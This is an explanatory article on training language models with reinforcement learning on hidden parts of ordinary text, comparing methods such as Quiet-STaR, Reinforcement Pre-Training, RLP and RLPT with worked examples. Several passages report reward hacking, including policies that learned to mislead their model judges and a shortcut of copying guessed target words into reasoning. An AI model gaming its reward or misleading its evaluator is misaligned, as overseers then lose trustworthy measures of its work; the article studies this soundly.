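# Turning open-ended text into verifiable prediction targets for reinforcement learning

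## What does it take to make ordinary text checkable?

Reinforcement learning on text prediction is a family of methods for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each method hides part of an existing text, has the model produce something in its place, and scores the result against what the writer wrote. Researchers developed most of these methods in 2025 and 2026. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right, and these methods are meant to extend it to ordinary prose.

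### Tokens, rewards and checks

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The first stage of its training, pre-training, consists of *next-token prediction*: the training program runs through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, pre-training maximizes

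$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Nobody has to label anything, because every text supplies its own targets. According to AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up this one procedure by a factor of about a million. Since then developers have put more of their effort into a further stage, reinforcement learning.

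In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, and a number called the *reward* measures how good that text is. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Researchers call the model the *policy* because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs. The output usually includes a *chain of thought*, which is the working the model writes before its answer. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models. Asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the model lists the primes, adds them up and answers 77. A program extracts the 77, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1, regardless of the quality of the working.

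This setup is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. *Tulu 3* replaced the usual learned scoring model with a fixed function that returns a constant if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of tests that the program must pass. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which trained a model called R1-Zero without the customary first step of training on example solutions. The model received one reward for correct final answers and another for putting its working inside designated tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

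The reward still has to become a change in the model. Many of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model attempts a question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt, including the working, and lowers it for the other three, within limits that stop any single update from going too far. If the model had been right three times out of four, each success would have earned only +0.58, so a rare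 success changes the model more than a common one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, which matters a good deal when the questions come from ordinary text. Lambert notes that some developers discard such groups and refill the batch.

### Why checkable questions run short

RLVR needs questions with known answers. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which was 1.6 passes through roughly 208,000 different questions. The base model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The comparison is a bit unfair because the model makes sixteen long attempts at each question, but the gap in raw material is still enormous. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) say in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* that this scarcity of verifiable answers confines RLVR to particular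 domains.

Writing more questions helps only in subjects where a program can mark the answers. Lambert contrasts summing primes with explaining opportunity cost in economics. A good explanation has to be clear, accurate and complete, and a program can't determine that by comparing it with a stored answer. Even where a stored answer exists, automated verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes corrections to the training for both kinds of error.

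The obvious substitute is another model. Developers can train a *reward model* on people's preferences between responses, or prompt a language model to grade the output as a *model judge*. Both make systematic mistakes, and over thousands of training steps the policy tends to find and exploit them. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the reward goes up without any improvement in what it was supposed to measure. DeepSeek-AI saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The company did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, and in the last reinforcement stage for the finished R1 model, it used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. It also conceded that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

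Using a better judge does not reliably prevent reward hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges that reason before they score and judges that don't. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges hacked the reward in the familiar way. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored very well when a stronger model evaluated them, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to mislead that model too. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is also a poor guide to how safe it is to train against. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared two judges and found that policies exploited the more accurate one more often. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judges working from a prompt alone are easy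 to exploit even on mathematical answers.

So there is a reliable kind of reward with too little material, and an unreliable kind that applies to almost anything.

### Hiding part of the text

Pre-training has always had plenty of targets because the text itself supplies the answers. Reinforcement learning can use the same source by hiding part of any text, letting the model think or write, and scoring the result against the hidden part. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies this idea to raw pre-training text, with the model generating intermediate reasoning where it would once have learned the text token by token.

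The methods differ in what text they hide, what they score, and how they use the hidden text to score it. They can hide a single token, a longer passage, or a whole document. If they hide a whole document, the model sees only an instruction describing what to write. They can score the model's prediction, its chain of thought, or a finished piece of writing. To do the scoring, a program can match strings, read off the probability that the model gives to the hidden text, or pass the hidden text and the model's text to a second model for comparison.

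These seemingly minor choices can reverse which output the training encourages. For example, a program might hide the last three words of the invented sentence "The bakery had closed at noon, so Marta went home without any bread." The model then makes two attempts at continuing it.

- In attempt A the working runs "the shop is shut, so she couldn't buy what she came for", and the prediction is "empty-handed".
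- In attempt B the working runs "people in a hurry leave things behind", and the prediction is "without her keys".

Most readers would say that A understood the sentence and B didn't. Here is how some possible checks would score them, using made-up but plausible probabilities and treating each word as one token.

| Check | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the first predicted word match "without"? | 0 | 1 |
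| Does the whole prediction match "without any bread"? | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "without any bread" after the working | −3.3 | −6.5 |
| Does a model judge find the same meaning? | 1 | 0 |

Matching the next token rewards B because "without" happens to be the right word. Matching the whole phrase rewards neither attempt, so the pair produces no training signal under GRPO.

The probability row scores the working and ignores the predictions. Suppose that with no working the model gives the three hidden words probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. Their product is 0.005, and its natural logarithm is about −5.3. After A's working, the probabilities become 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60, the product rises to 0.036, and the logarithm is −3.3. A's working made the real ending about seven times as likely, even though A then wrote something else. B's working makes a forgotten object more likely, so bread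 becomes less likely than it was with no working. This check gives partial credit where string matching gives none, and it needs no outside judge. It does require a model that can estimate reasonably well which endings follow from the working.

The judge gives the same verdict a reader would, at least on this example. Using a judge also brings back the risk of reward hacking, because the policy can learn to produce endings that the judge accepts for bad reasons.

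Hiding the whole sentence changes the task again. The model now sees only an instruction, such as to write a very short story about Marta's wasted trip to the bakery. Suppose it writes, "Marta found the bakery shut and went home empty-handed." We can't expect an exact match with the original, so a simple string check has to count shared words instead. Five of the nine words in the model's sentence appear in the original. But "Marta went home. The bakery had bread at noon." would score higher, because all nine of its words appear in the original, even though it gets the story backwards.

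In each example, the hidden text is only one of the possible good endings. Any correct solution to the primes question arrives at 77, but Marta can go home in any number of ways, and the stored answer records only the one the writer picked. All of these checks are verifiable in the sense that a program can compute them, but how closely they track quality varies.

### Morris's proposal

*How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (Morris, 2025) proposed the most ambitious version of the idea, which was to run reinforcement learning on next-token prediction across the entire web. The figure in the title is roughly the amount of computation Morris believed had gone into training the model Grok 3, nearly all of it without reinforcement learning.

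He began because he was dissatisfied with the existing approach, in which developers build one checkable environment after another. Every domain needs its own verifier. Code has to run before anyone can score it, so expensive graphics processors sit idle while ordinary processors run the tests. Nobody knows which skills to include in the training mixture or how to combine them. He pointed to OpenThoughts, a dataset for training reasoning models, whose questions cover only four categories: code, mathematics, science and puzzles. Training runs also lasted a few thousand steps at most, compared with millions for pre-training.

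In his alternative, the model would think at some point in a web page, predict what comes next, and be rewarded for how well it predicted the real text. He argued that web text is the only data that has really worked for building more capable models, and that current models are too small to have absorbed all of it. He also argued that mathematics and code are easy to check and commercially useful but have no special connection with reasoning. His main argument was that next-token prediction is already verifiable, and that checking a mathematical answer is "spiritually no different" from checking whether the model produced the right tokens.

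Ordinary pre-training already improves next-token prediction, and it uses far less compute than reinforcement learning because it doesn't have to generate long chains of thought at every step. Morris still argues for reinforcement learning because the web mostly lacks the thinking that led to the text people published. Supervised training can't teach reasoning for which no examples exist. Reinforcement learning can sample many lines of thought and strengthen the ones that helped, including some that no person would have written down.

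That answer seems right as far as it goes. The argument depends more on the "spiritually no different" claim, which is shakier. Both checks compare an output with a stored string, but a sum that fails the check is wrong, whereas "empty-handed" failed and was still fine. He also writes that models learn something from reinforcement learning that pre-training doesn't give them, and that it mainly draws out capabilities they already have. These two claims are in some tension. If the second is more accurate, practising on the whole web might make a model better at using what it knows without teaching it much more.

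Morris didn't know whether the reward should be based on single tokens, runs of tokens, similarity between strings or the model's own evaluation of its output, or how often the model should reason before predicting. He also saw that general text is badly suited to this training in one respect. Mathematics problems are hard to answer at a glance but often easier with some working, so reinforcement learning has something to strengthen. Many tokens in ordinary prose are either easy to predict without reasoning or impossible to predict even with it. In the bakery sentence, almost any model can guess the "at" in "closed at noon", but none can work out that the customer's name is Marta. With an exact-match reward under GRPO, all the attempts in a group tend to get the same score in both cases, so the computation spent on them is wasted.

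He hoped that scale alone would average out the noise, perhaps to the point where the exact reward stopped mattering, but the post contains no experiments that test this. The one existing attempt he discussed was Reinforcement Pre-Training, which rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly after thinking. He thought it was just fine-tuning on a small mathematics dataset under a grander name.

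## How can the next token of a text serve as a reward?

The idea of rewarding a model's thoughts for improving its predictions dates from March 2024, more than a year before Morris's post. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older method called STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. STaR has a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trains it on the reasoning that led to right answers. Quiet-STaR replaces the questions with ordinary text, which is full of unstated reasoning, such as the steps a proof leaves out. A model that works out the missing steps should predict the rest of the page better.

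### Quiet-STaR

At every token of a web page, the model writes several short thoughts about what follows. It then predicts the next few real tokens with each thought in view. Before training, the thoughts mostly get in the way, so a small extra network learns how much weight to give the prediction made with the thought and how much to give the one made without it. The reward for a thought at position $j$ is

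$$r_j = \log p_j(\text{true next tokens}) - \log \bar{p}_j(\text{true next tokens})$$

where $p_j$ is the blended prediction after that thought and $\bar{p}_j$ is the average over all the thoughts sampled at the same position. A thought earns a positive reward if it did better than the average one. Scoring several tokens makes the reward depend less on the writer's exact next word and more on what the passage goes on to say.

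Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a collection of mathematical and technical web pages. They then tested it on questions it had not trained on, without having it write out any working before the answer. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training with the same method on general web text gave smaller gains, raising accuracy to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA.

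The thoughts made little difference on the average token. They helped mainly on hard tokens, such as the name of the theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. This fits Morris's complaint that most words in ordinary prose are either obvious or unguessable. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model writes a whole thought for every token it reads. A year later, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tried to keep the benefit while training the model in stages to do without the written thoughts.

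### The repetition shortcut

Dong and colleagues, who introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), object that a model can easily hack a reward for helpful thoughts by repeating the target token inside the thought. Language models readily copy from their own context, so a word that appears in the thought becomes more probable just afterwards, whether or not any reasoning led to it.

The model can't see the target while it is thinking, so the shortcut amounts to guessing the next word and writing the guess down early, in the thought. This is less serious than fooling a judge, because a correct guess is still a correct prediction. But training may then reinforce guesses the model could have made anyway, with no reasoning in the thought.

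Quiet-STaR drops negative rewards from the part of training that adjusts the thoughts, which makes guessing the next word a more attractive shortcut than it needs to be. Training reinforces a lucky guess but doesn't penalize an unlucky one. Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards because this kept training stable, and they conceded that it might introduce some bias. Scoring several tokens ahead makes the shortcut less attractive, since one guessed word does little to help predict the words after it.

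Dong and colleagues make the objection in passing and don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. The best evidence comes from Quiet-STaR itself, which reports that some of the most useful thoughts were close to being continuations of the text. In one case the thought was "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the actual text continued with "trickiest for students". The thought is a paraphrase of the target rather than a copy, and it's hard to say whether it counts as reasoning.

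### Reinforcement Pre-Training

In RPT, from June 2025, the model reads a text up to some position, writes a long chain of thought, and then puts its prediction of what comes next in a marked box. The reward depends only on the contents of the box, so the model gets no reward for mentioning the right word in its chain of thought unless it also puts that word in the box.

The check is a little more complicated than comparing two tokens, because the model may write something longer than one token or split the characters differently. Dong and colleagues compare raw bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. Let $\bar{y}$ be the prediction as a string of bytes, $l$ its length, and $\bar{x}$ the true continuation. Then

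$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar{y} = \bar{x}[1:l] \text{ and } l \in \mathcal{L} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of lengths at which a token of the true text ends. They call this the *prefix-matching reward*. Suppose the context is "The bakery had closed at noon, so Marta went home" and the text continues " without any bread", with each word and the space before it forming one token. The prediction " without" earns 1, and so does " without any". The prediction " with" earns 0. Its characters are all correct, but it stops in the middle of a token, and without the boundary condition a model could collect rewards for naming first letters. Leaving out the space before "without" also earns 0, and the prompt warns the model about this.

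A long prediction earns no more than a short one when both are correct, and it is more likely to be wrong. So although the rule accepts predictions of several tokens, it gives the model no reason to predict more than the next one.

The training text was Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Many tokens in a solution are obvious, so Dong and colleagues first ran a small model over the text and measured the *entropy* of its predictions at each position. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more candidates. They discarded the low-entropy positions, which removed the obvious tokens but kept the unguessable ones, because those also have high entropy. From step 500, they also discarded groups whose attempts all earned the same reward (dynamic sampling).

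The policy was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each position in the text, it wrote eight chains of thought, each predicting a single token and limited to roughly 8,000 tokens, and GRPO compared them. Each step covered 256 positions, and the main run lasted 1,000 steps, for a total of about 256,000 positions and two million chains of thought.

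Dong and colleagues tested the trained model on 200 problems held out of training. They sorted token positions by entropy, and even their "easy" group leaves out tokens the model was nearly sure of.

| Accuracy at predicting the next token (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original model, predicting after reasoning | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
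| RPT model, predicting after reasoning | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The gain over direct prediction is between 3.3 and 4.1 points, enough to match the average accuracy of a sister model more than twice the size that predicted directly. Before RPT, the model could barely predict the next token when asked to reason about it (middle row). Other wordings of the prompt helped only slightly, with the best of seven reaching 6%. The training therefore first had to teach the model how to do this unusual task. Most of the rise from 3% to 45% only recovers the accuracy the model already had when predicting directly, and reasoning added the last few points.

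The model's thoughts give some idea of what it learned. In one example, a page on vector magnitude breaks off after "go over some". The model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates, describes how educational pages are usually laid out, and raises the possibility that a new heading comes next. This reasoning is sensible, but it is more about document conventions than about vectors.

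Better prediction matters mainly if it helps with other tasks. Dong and colleagues trained the RPT model with ordinary RLVR on 256 questions with checkable answers and tested it on another 200. It scored 58.3%, against 52.7% for the original model after the same training, a difference of about eleven questions. Most of that lead existed before RLVR, when the scores were 56.3% and 51.2%, so RPT gave a better starting point and perhaps slightly faster improvement. A third model, which had continued with standard next-token training on the same mathematics data, fell to 10.7% before RLVR and recovered only to 13.0% after it. The terse published solutions had presumably overwritten its habit of reasoning at length, which would make it a weak baseline.

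The gains were smaller on broader multiple-choice exams. RPT raised accuracy from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, which covers fourteen subject areas, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on the graduate-level SuperGPQA. The RPT model also scored 14.6 points higher on MMLU-Pro than a 32-billion-parameter model that had to answer without reasoning. The original 14-billion-parameter model already beat that larger model by 12 points without RPT, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of reasoning before answering.

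*Reinforcement Pre-Training* acknowledges its main limits. The corpus was mostly mathematical, so the results don't show how well the method works on general text, the intended source of targets. Nearly all the experiments used one size of model. That model could already reason, so it is unclear whether RPT would work on a model fresh from pre-training.

### RLP

In October 2025 a team mostly at NVIDIA went back to rewarding the thought. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a thought $c$ and then read off the probability that it gives to the true next token $x$. From the logarithm of that probability they subtract the logarithm of the probability given by a second copy of the model, which sees the same text but no thought:

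$$r(c) = \log P_{\text{model}}(x \mid \text{text so far}, c) - \log P_{\text{copy}}(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

If the copy gives "without" a probability of 0.10 and the thought raises it to 0.30, the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A thought that lowers it to 0.05 gets a reward of about −0.69. The average reward over the text equals the reduction in *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability that pre-training minimizes. The model doesn't have to name the token, and every thought gets a graded score.

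The second copy lags behind the model being trained. After each step, its parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the model's current ones. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would become too easy to beat, while a copy with no lag would shrink the reward towards zero. They also say the lag discourages reward hacking.

That explanation runs into a problem in their own algebra. They sample a group of thoughts for the same token and train on each reward minus the group's mean. The copy's log-probability is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels:

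$$r(c_i) - \bar{r} = \log P_{\text{model}}(x \mid \text{text so far}, c_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \log P_{\text{model}}(x \mid \text{text so far}, c_k)$$

In the published algorithm, researchers can use the copy to see whether thinking helps, but it has no effect on what the model learns. The training signal is very close to Quiet-STaR's, except that it uses one token instead of several and keeps the negative rewards. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four speeds for the copy and found averages between 38.82% and 39.54%. If the code matches the algorithm, those differences are due to chance and give a rough idea of how much two identical runs can differ.

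The cancellation also explains why training can reinforce a thought that makes the prediction worse, provided the other thoughts make it even worse. In their example, four thoughts earn −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, and the last gets a positive advantage. They show that reinforcing such a thought still moves the average in the right direction.

RLP needs no entropy filter. In principle it could reward a thought at every token, but the experiments pick one random token per document and sample sixteen thoughts for it. The repetition shortcut is still possible, since a thought that contains the right word will raise that word's probability. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read fifty thoughts and found them grammatical, relevant and written like scratch work in the style of the text. This is evidence against gibberish, but a thought that was just a good guess at the continuation would also fit that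 description.

They tested RLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had finished pre-training, and on an unfinished version of the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The scores below are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks. "Post-training" means supervised training on worked examples followed by RLVR, the same for every model.

| Model and stage | Without RLP (%) | With RLP (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain |
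|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before post-training | 30.32 | 36.03 | 5.7 | 19% |
| Qwen, after post-training | 39.34 | 42.51 | 3.2 | 8% |
| Nemotron, before post-training | 42.81 | 61.32 | 18.5 | 43% |
| Nemotron, after post-training | 65.31 | 68.09 | 2.8 | 4% |

The paper switches between relative gains and percentage-point gains with little warning. In the abstract, the 19% gain for Qwen is relative, but the 23% gain in Nemotron's science average is in percentage points (from 34.51% to 57.26%). The introduction gives Nemotron's overall relative gain as 35%, but the results section gives 43%, which matches the scores.

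The second baseline for Qwen is the same model after further ordinary pre-training on the same tokens. It reached 30.85% before post-training and 39.90% after, so ordinary training on the extra text helped very little. But RLP uses far more computation per token, and its lead over a baseline with a matching compute budget was about 5 points on a slightly different average. Nemotron's baseline had completed all 20 trillion tokens of pre-training, while the RLP version branched off at 19.8 trillion and then trained on only 250 million more.

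Most of Nemotron's large gain disappears once both versions go through post-training, with the lead shrinking from 18.5 points to 2.8. Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains persist and compound. They do persist, but they shrink rather than compound. RLP seems to have taught the model early something that post-training would have taught it anyway, plus a little extra. The gains were also uneven, and before post-training, Nemotron's accuracy on the AMC23 mathematics competition fell from 70.63% to 57.19%.

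The evidence for RLP on text outside mathematics is better than the evidence for RPT. After short runs on six different corpora, Qwen's average rose from 34.19% to between 41.43% and 43.36%, and web data alone brought it to 42.13%. But the paper describes this web data as question-and-answer pairs, so it resembles an exam more than a novel or a news story would. The RLP model also predicted Wikipedia text better. Its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, fell from 5.83 to 4.48 on WikiText-103.

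Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RPT and RLP on Qwen. When trained on the same mathematics documents, RLP averaged 43.35% and RPT 41.69%, even though RPT received rewards at many more positions. With matched computation on a broader dataset, RLP scored 42.86% and RPT 35.68%, a gap of 7.2 points, or 20% in relative terms (16% in the appendix). However, they used their own version of RPT on a small base model, without the reasoning training that Dong and colleagues' model started with. Rewarding only correct guesses gives such a model little to learn from.

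### Rewarding hidden steps

*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) applies the idea to models that don't write out their reasoning, and so have no text in which to repeat the target. A looped language model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token, and it can stop early once it has done enough passes. *LoopRPT* rewards each pass according to the log-probability the true next token would get if the model stopped there. It compares this with the log-probability from a slowly updated copy of the model, as in RLP, and subtracts a penalty for using more passes than the copy needs.

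Tang and colleagues used LoopRPT to train two small models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, on Omni-MATH. The larger one improved from 34.52% to 38.10% on hard tokens when it used all four passes, and from 81.76% to 85.36% on GSM8K. It also used fewer passes than before when it could stop early. The smaller model gained less than a point on both. It rose from 20.6% to 37.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but ordinary next-token training on the same data got it to 29.4%, so about half of the gain needed no reinforcement learning. LoopRPT's training objective also contains an ordinary next-token term, weighted towards the more useful passes. Accuracy fell most when Tang and colleagues removed this term together with another that keeps the stopping points varied. The method is therefore partly pre-training with a weighted loss, and its results are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning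 than its name suggests.

Their paper also reproduces an odd finding from RPT. Prompting an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B to reason before predicting the next token lowered its accuracy on easy tokens from 47.49% to 10.70%.

### What each reward teaches

RPT and RLP use the same hidden token, but they push the model towards different behaviour wherever a text could reasonably continue in more than one way. Suppose three tokens could come next, with true probabilities $p$ of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The model names each of them with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. Under exact match its expected reward is the chance that its guess and the text agree:

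$$\sum_i p_i q_i = 0.40\,q_1 + 0.35\,q_2 + 0.25\,q_3$$

Suppose the next token has three candidates, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Under an exact-match reward, a model that always guesses the first earns 0.40 on average, while one that guesses in proportion to the probabilities earns $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$. The average reward is the mean of the three probabilities, weighted by how often the model guesses each token, so no other strategy earns more than 0.40. Exact match therefore trains the model to always guess the most likely token, even when that token is wrong 60% of the time, and never to guess the second, which is nearly as likely.

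With a log-probability reward, the model states a probability for each token and gets the logarithm of the one it gave to the token that turned up. The expected reward is $\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. To see what maximizes it, subtract the score for stating the true probabilities:

$$\sum_i p_i \log q_i - \sum_i p_i \log p_i = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \log \sum_i p_i \frac{q_i}{p_i} = \log 1 = 0$$

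The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. No set of stated probabilities can score higher on average than the true probabilities, which score −1.08 here. A model that puts 0.90 on the first token and 0.05 on each of the others scores −1.84, and one that puts everything on the first token scores minus infinity, because one of the others will eventually occur.

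This also limits how much reward the repetition shortcut can get in RLP. If a thought names one candidate and pushes its probability to 0.90, it gains reward when the guess is right and loses much more when it's wrong. Varying the guess from one thought to the next doesn't help, because RLP scores each thought separately. If the thoughts pick candidates in proportion to the true probabilities, the predictions averaged over many thoughts are nearly right, but the average reward is only about −2.00. Each individual thought has to leave the alternatives open. Guessing and copying helps only when the model is close to certain, in which case there is little to think about.

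Without the thought, RLP's reward is the quantity that ordinary pre-training already maximizes, so everything new in these methods has to come from the thoughts. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes the same connection to pre-training for log-probability rewards in general, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes it by treating pre-training as reinforcement learning with a one-token output.

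Exact match also wastes more attempts. If the model has a 20% chance of naming the right token, all eight attempts miss about 17% of the time, and GRPO gets no learning signal from that position. At a 1% chance, all eight miss 92% of the time. A log-probability reward still distinguishes a thought that raised the token's probability from 1% to 3% from one that left it unchanged. This advantage grows when the hidden text is longer than one token, because exact matches become very rare.

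The choice may matter less in mathematics, where often only one next step is valid and the most likely token is the right one. Dong and colleagues tried giving wrong predictions partial credit equal to the probability the model assigned to them, and got about the same results. Narrative prose is a harder case. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and medical staff. The text says she is a nurse, though "doctor" would also fit, and the model already leans towards "nurse". *BOW* criticises both RPT and RLP because they favour reasoning that argues Mary must be a nurse whenever "nurse" is the recorded word.

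The complaint is only partly right for RLP. The same thought would be penalized heavily on pages where Mary turns out to be a doctor, and over enough similar pages these penalties should correct the overcommitment. But the model may meet very few such pages, and each update uses only one recorded word. RPT's reward favors overcommitment however many pages there are.

Shen and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 positions from long-form stories, using their own simplified versions of both rewards. They then ran ten tests of general reasoning and knowledge. After training with the exact-match version, both models scored lower than before on all ten tests, and each lost about 12 points on MMLU-Pro. With the RLP-style version, scores improved in eleven of the twenty model-test combinations, and most changes were small.

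Shen and colleagues propose an alternative in which the model describes the range of plausible next words. A second, frozen model then reads only the description and predicts the word, and the reward is the probability it gives to the true one. Because the reward is a plain probability rather than a logarithm, the calculation from the exact-match case applies again, and the expected reward is still highest when the description points to a single word. Shen and colleagues did see some descriptions shrink to a short list of candidates, and they added a penalty to discourage this. With the penalty, the method beat the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on seven of the ten tests and roughly tied with the other.

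These are a competitor's baselines, and the models had already been tuned to follow instructions, an ability that more training on raw text tends to damage. A filter had also removed the trivial positions from the stories, so the exact-match reward was applied to the kind of token it was designed for.

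## How can a missing sentence or passage be checked?

Exact matching quickly becomes impractical as the hidden text gets longer. A model that gives every token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.9, which is very high for prose, reproduces the sentence in about 12% of its attempts. At 0.5 per token, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Many of the failed attempts may be good completions, as "empty-handed" was for the bakery sentence, but they receive no reward.

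Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From P(y|x) to P(y)* that prediction rewards in general, including RPT and RLP, don't test reasoning rigorously. Their reason is that a text, unlike a mathematics problem with a definite answer, has many valid continuations, but the reward is tied to the recorded one. This criticism applies more to exact match than to log-probability rewards, which on average favour leaving some probability on the alternatives. Their method, PreRL, avoids the problem by using mathematics problems. It samples solutions to 7,500 problems with known answers, checks the answers, and then adjusts the probability of each solution without conditioning on the question. This may well be a good way to train on mathematics problems, but it doesn't provide a way to check open-ended text.

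### Comparing meanings with a judge

A more direct fix is to compare meanings instead of strings. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT), by a team mostly at the Chinese company Tencent, does this with a model judge. RLPT, which is distinct from RPT and RLP, predicts whole sentences, although Tan and colleagues list it among the next-token methods.

The team splits each text into sentences and hides one. The model reasons about the gap and then writes a sentence to fill it. In one version of the task, it sees only the text before the gap. In the other, it also sees the sentence after the gap, which rules out many continuations that would otherwise be fine. Training mixes the two and maximizes

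$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{next}}[r] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{middle}}[r]$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the judge's verdict, either 1 or 0.

At first, the judge gave a 1 only if the prediction had exactly the same content as the hidden sentence. This rejected many reasonable predictions, because sentences carry very different amounts of information and the model often wrote several sentences' worth at once. In a mathematical text, one sentence might contain a single formula and the next might solve a whole subproblem. The team therefore showed the judge several of the sentences that follow and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage in meaning. Training became more stable, the model wrote longer responses, and it did better on mathematics tests. However, as with RPT's prefix rule, a long correct prediction gets no more reward than a short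 one.

The training text came from Wikipedia, research papers and online discussions, plus a curated set of mathematics questions with answers. The team first gave three base models some supervised training in following instructions, because otherwise they couldn't attempt the task. The table compares each model's accuracy after this supervised training with its accuracy after RLPT.

| Test (accuracy in %) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
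|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.4 → 59.4 | 77.8 → 80.8 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.7 → 36.2 | 59.7 → 64.8 | 64.9 → 68.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 16.7 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 39.4 | 45.5 → 47.5 |
| SuperGPQA | 15.8 → 19.2 | 32.3 → 34.3 | 37.8 → 40.1 |
| KOR-Bench (unfamiliar rules) | 39.1 → 39.4 | 50.7 → 56.7 | 55.1 → 55.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 14.4 → 15.9 | 51.7 → 52.7 | 57.6 → 59.7 |

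The average gains are about 3 points for Llama, 4 for the smaller Qwen and 2 for the larger one. Llama's gain on GPQA-Diamond is the largest in the table but probably the least meaningful. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model that scores 16.7% is likely failing to give valid answers rather than lacking scientific knowledge.

RLPT raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% it reached with ordinary RLVR. RLPT followed by RLVR gave 29.9%. It's surprising that sentence prediction did about as well as training on checked answers, but the curated mathematics questions make it hard to know how much of the gain came from ordinary text. The tables also don't include a model trained on the same material with plain next-token prediction. The version of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* that appeared at the ACL conference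 in July 2026 reports gains for Qwen3-8B of 4.6% in continued pre-training and 3.4% as a starting point for post-training.

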